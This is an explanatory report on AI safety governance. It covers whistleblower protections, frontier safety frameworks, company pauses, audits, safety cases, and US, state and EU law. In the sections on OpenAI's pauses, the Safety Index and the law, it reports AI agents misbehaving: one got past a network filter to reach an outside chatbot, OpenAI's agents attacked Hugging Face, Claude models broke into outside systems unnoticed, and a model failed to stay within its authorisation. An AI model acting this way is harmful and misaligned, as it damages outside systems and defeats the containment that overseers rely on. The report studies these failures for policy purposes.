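Investigating warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are wrong. Investigating 100 warnings at $200,000 each would cost $20 million. A single correct warning that prevents $100 million in damage would justify the expense. This argument is weaker if the regulator has only a few qualified staff, because false alarms could delay the investigation of the correct warning.

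The concern about secrets depends on who receives them, because a regulator can keep a design confidential, but nobody can make it secret again once a newspaper has published it. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed, when an employee reasonably expects them to be futile or to lead to retaliation, or when a serious danger is imminent. They would exclude classified information but not trade secrets. Their proposal would be easier to defend if it also required the employee to reveal no more than the public needs to understand the danger.

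Sayidali and colleagues also worry about secrecy agreements that deter staff from speaking up. A researcher may not know that a court would refuse to enforce such an agreement, or may fear the consequences of testing it in court. The bill would make these contracts unenforceable against a protected disclosure, but would not punish a company for writing them. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that prohibits companies from imposing a silencing agreement, whether or not it silences anyone. One case under that rule ended in an $18 million penalty. California's SB 53 already goes further than the federal bill on this point, because it forbids developers to make such contracts with covered employees.

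Sayidali and colleagues would also extend protection to outside testers. A company can cut off an unpaid tester's access after an inconvenient finding, and the bill would not apply because the company does not pay the tester. The researchers accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to remove someone. A law would therefore have to determine whether a company removed a tester for attacking real systems or for writing an embarrassing report, and the same tester may have done both.

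### Proving retaliation and paying for it

Under both SB 53 and the bill, an employee must first show that her warning contributed to her punishment, and the company must then justify the punishment. The first step may be difficult because the company holds the emails and meeting notes. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming that punishment within 90 days of a warning is retaliation unless the company proves otherwise.

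That presumption would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a company dismisses 2% of its staff in any 90-day period for ordinary reasons, and 4% of those who have recently raised a concern. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about half of the dismissals in the second group would have happened anyway. An employee who expected to lose her job could also submit a warning to protect herself. But a company with a genuine reason should have records from before the warning, and it can produce them much more easily than a dismissed employee can obtain evidence of its motives.

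Sayidali and colleagues' remaining proposal is for the law to state that taking back an employee's equity is a form of retaliation, because courts might not read the bill's general wording that way. The bill also provides for double back pay without specifying whether that includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half were cash, doubling the cash alone would give an engineer who lost a year's pay the full $557,000. But leaving out the shares would matter most at a company whose value is growing quickly. If the shares had since risen fivefold, she would have lost about $1.7 million and would recover only a third of it.

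Neither sum would mean much to the company. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For OpenAI, with revenue of about $40 billion a year, that could be $400 million. They also propose prison sentences for individuals who deliberately retaliate, which they expect to work mainly as a deterrent.

Many staff at American developers have visas that depend on their employer. Money would not help an employee who had to leave the country when she lost her job. Gitau and colleagues propose that someone who can credibly show retaliation should receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending.

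## Company commitments, outside audits and laws on safety and security

Legal protection for whistleblowers prevents harm only if an employee notices a danger and speaks up. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed other remedies that could work even when nobody does. They recommended that developers guard their models as well as the best government agencies guard their secrets, and combine different kinds of safeguards so that no single failure could cause a disaster. Outside teams would look for hazards in the models, while a chief risk officer and an internal audit team checked how the company managed risk. The most demanding proposal would require a developer to show that its plans were safe before training or releasing a model, rather than leaving others to show that they were dangerous.

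### How a frontier safety framework works

Developers make most of their commitments in frontier safety frameworks, their published rules on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. A company names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help. It sets a threshold for that ability and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have particular safeguards before it continues, and senior executives decide whether the evidence is good enough. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

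A threshold protects people only if the tests detect the ability in time. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. In testing the model completes 45%, so the company releases it without the safeguards. A month later a customer gives it better tools and it completes 60%. A more careful company would add the safeguards at, say, 30% and repeat the tests during training with the best tools it could find.

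### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It said then that it would have to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

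GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But some future safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND's security level 4, the level needed against standard operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted its decisions to be more transparent, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a roadmap for safety work and public Risk Reports, with rules for review by outside experts. These measures give outsiders more information about the risk, but the policy no longer commits the company to stop when the risk is too high.

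In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled hearing from Anthropic employees on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy was binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other developer should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Min (2026), in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that companies are backing away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

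Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Any developer can also make the same argument, and if three companies each promise to pause once the other two have done so, none of them has to pause first.

### OpenAI stops some of its work

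A company can pause without having promised to, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI paused more of its work than Anthropic did. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, which is roughly how a safety framework should work.

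OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks while preparing its latest models for release, according to Axios. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

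On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The shelved release is the best evidence so far that safety tests can stop a launch, because OpenAI gave up a product it had already scheduled. The training pauses are less reassuring, since they came after agents had reached outside systems. OpenAI also set its own conditions for restarting, and the public had no independent way to check which work had stopped. A pause does not protect the weights of existing models from theft, and a company may keep using a model internally after shelving its release.

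### Oversight inside the company

Executives who want to launch a product should not be the only judges of whether it is safe. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett suggests that AI companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, as many banks do. Day to day, researchers and product teams manage the risks their work creates. A separate risk department, perhaps led by a chief risk officer, advises them and challenges their judgement. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than to the executives.

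Schuett argues that this would reveal risks nobody was managing and help the board supervise the executives. In a later paper he adds that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An auditor at OpenAI might have noticed, for instance, that the automatic monitors covering most of its internal programming did not cover its hacking tests.

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the "three lines of defence" model had given banks a false sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI company that adopts the same structure could have the same problem.

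A board committee can give safety staff some of that status. Since 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the authority to delay a launch. But directors meet only occasionally and know little about a model beyond what staff tell them. Barkett and colleagues want companies to record and answer every safety objection in writing, and to pass it upwards through a separate reporting line. Written answers would make it harder for directors to say later that they had never heard the objection, though bad decisions would still be possible.

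### Embedded evaluators and safety cases

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to its staff and unpublished records. Dario Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would have them too. They can follow up an odd remark in a meeting or ask for records the company would never have chosen to publish. Their main weakness is that they usually depend on the company's permission.

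Such evaluators could review a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases come closest to the burden of proof that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted. Suppose a company argues that nobody can use its new model for a serious cyberattack. It might show that filters block such requests, monitors catch most attempts to get round the filters, and an unfiltered copy would be hard to steal. If the evaluator finds that the monitors miss half of the staged attempts, the argument fails even though the other two claims are true.

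Companies normally choose and pay their own evaluators, which gives evaluators an incentive to be lenient. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, expects evaluators without a government licence to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A company might also hire several evaluators and publish only the report it likes. If it hires five, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the evaluator, or by requiring the company to disclose every evaluation it commissions.

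Barkett and colleagues go further and propose that evaluators get their funding from sources other than the companies they examine. They cite the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes independently of the industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full.

There is also no agreement on what an audit should measure. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants lawmakers to define this first, possibly with help from international standards bodies. The request is fair, because an auditor can easily confirm that a company followed its own procedure but may have no standard for judging whether the procedure was any good.

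### The AI Safety Index

For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public information and the companies' own answers to a survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that no company received an A in any category, and that all nine failed on existential threats.

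Mistral, which came last, objected that the criteria did not suit a developer of open models. The objection has some merit, because a company that publishes its weights cannot monitor or ban users and will lose marks for that. But the lack of these safeguards is a real risk. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also did not respond to the survey, so their low marks may partly reflect how little they disclosed.

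An overall grade also combines very different things. Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led five of the six categories even though the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements".

The index came out on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Claude models had been breaking into outside systems since January, but Anthropic did not yet know this. Anthropic and OpenAI, ranked first and second, both had serious containment failures that the experts could not have known about. The ranking may still be right about which companies are more careful, but a good grade did not guarantee that a company's tests were under control.

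### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act make some of these practices legally required. Developers may sign the EU's code of practice as a way of showing that they comply with the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and signatories to the code must write a framework |
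| Security of weights | The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights | The Act requires adequate security, and signatories must state which attackers theirs should stop |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Without undue delay under the Act, and within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Companies must disclose whether they use it, but need not do so | The code normally expects it, with exceptions |
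| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed SB 315, which Wiblin counts among the flagship state AI laws, along with California's and New York's.

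None of the rules in the table sets a fixed security level for weights. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, including the theft of weights.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody either. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents' behaviour counted as deceiving the company in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even a broader duty would not have produced an early report of Claude's break-ins, because Anthropic had not yet noticed them.

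The fines also differ greatly. With revenue of $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in enough to cover the Californian fine of $1 million about every 13 minutes, while a fine of 3% of revenue would cost it $1.2 billion. The Californian law probably relies more on publicity and the risk of lawsuits than on the fine.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. It goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 does not require an outside auditor. However, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that hired a lenient auditor or dropped the audit would face embarrassment but no penalty.

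Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had told the Senate that voluntary measures would not be enough. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The letter was about earlier transparency promises, but its objection applies equally to the accord, because the companies can decide how much scrutiny they face.

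### Congress considers a federal law

By the start of December 2026 Congress had not passed a federal law on frontier AI. The main dispute is over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would also stop states from adding new obligations in those areas.

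One of its authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, changed course on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under her new outline, state laws stricter than the federal one would remain in force. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Her outline would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. For example, a state might require audits less often than the federal law but require licensed auditors.

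US senators have been discussing a duty of care for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

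The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make review compulsory before certain AI models are released. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to these models for 30 days, extendable by another 30. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. Review is currently voluntary, under an executive order of 2 June. Making it compulsory would be a major change, but the requirement might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

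### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been privately showing legislators its own AI safety bill. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the department could then ask a federal court in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. The court could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could order a suspension.

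Anthropic's draft bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. A year earlier, Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 because it thought Washington was acting too slowly (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*).

Wiblin objects that any order to stop would expire after 45 days, and that the government would have to prove nothing less restrictive would work. He thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year would count as an imminent risk. The draft also lists the power to halt a dangerous model among those the states would lose, but the leaked text does not connect that item to the clause that overrides state law. As written, the states would keep the power, though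 Wiblin suspects a drafting error. Bullock was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Zvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the thresholds came from California's law and that courts should apply a meaningful standard because governments could abuse the power to stop a model. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt internal use and would require companies to report a model that breaks out of containment and reaches outside systems. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state powers and was considering how to prevent companies from seeking out favourable evaluators.

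Zvi welcomes the power over internal use, but thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He also complains that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the thresholds. It would have fallen below the threshold for suspending a model, but if Cimino describes the draft correctly, OpenAI would have had to report it.

Anthropic has good reason to fear political interference. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* recounts how the government used export controls in June 2026 to make the company suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Judicial review is a sensible protection against abuse, but allowing only the commerce secretary to go to court adds little to it. A hostile secretary could still bring a case, and if a negligent one did not, nobody else could. Wiblin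 suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the judge as a check without leaving the decision to act to one official.

Perhaps none of these bills will pass soon. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but was unsure how much a law would cover.

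### Which failures the measures address

An AI developer can have its model leaked or stolen, spend too little on safety research, improve capabilities faster than safety, or suppress internal warnings. Existing company commitments, outside audits and laws cover some of these failures better than others.

| Measure | Failures it mainly addresses | Who checks | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
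| Safety frameworks | Leaks and theft, capability outrunning safety | Mostly the company | OpenAI tightened controls on Astra, but several companies weakened their rules |
| Pauses and shelved releases | Capability outrunning safety | The company | One known release stopped by test results |
| Internal audit and board committees | All four, if they have real authority | The board | A mixed record in banking, little public evidence from AI |
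| Embedded evaluators | Capability outrunning safety, suppressed warnings | Outsiders, within limits the company accepts | Too recent to judge |
| State and EU laws | Leaks and theft, suppressed warnings, some control of dangerous abilities | Public officials | More disclosure, but no measured fall in accidents |
| White House accord | Depends on what the auditors examine | Outside auditors | None yet |

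Underinvestment is the most neglected of the four risks. None of these measures sets a minimum for safety research, and a company can satisfy most of them by paying for tests and reports rather than better methods of controlling its models. A strict duty to prove safety would push companies to fund this research, because a company without adequate methods could not proceed.

### Can the paperwork be complete while the danger grows?

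Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift often happens through those processes, as it did in NASA's reviews before the Challenger launch. They therefore doubt that more rules and compliance duties will be enough.

In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Specialists had completed a safety case for the aircraft shortly before. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe.

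The objection is strongest against rules that require only documents, and weaker against audits that test what happens in practice. An auditor could hide a dummy weights file in a developer's systems and stage 20 thefts of it during the year, without telling the security team when. If the team caught only eight, even the most thorough security policy could not make up for that. Auditors could also run unannounced tests of sandboxes and alarms. Staff can prepare for such exercises too, but much of that preparation would improve real security.

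### Do the rules burden careful companies most?

Opponents of regulation often say that it takes up responsible firms' time and money while reckless firms ignore it. Schruers adds that conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. That figure depends on the group's assumptions about productivity and covers state AI laws in general, few of which concern catastrophes. SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they hardly affect small firms.

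Among large developers, a rule that everyone must follow should burden the careful ones least, because they already do much of what it requires. It also protects them from being undercut by less careful rivals, but only if the law applies to those rivals. American states cannot easily regulate a company in China, for example, although the EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market.

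The objection applies most strongly to incident reporting. A developer that searches its records thoroughly may have more break-ins to report than one that never looks, and reporting them brings bad publicity and possible lawsuits. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying American aviation, where staff can report safety problems anonymously and without blame. Lawmakers could also require every developer to search its records, so that failing to look would itself be a violation.
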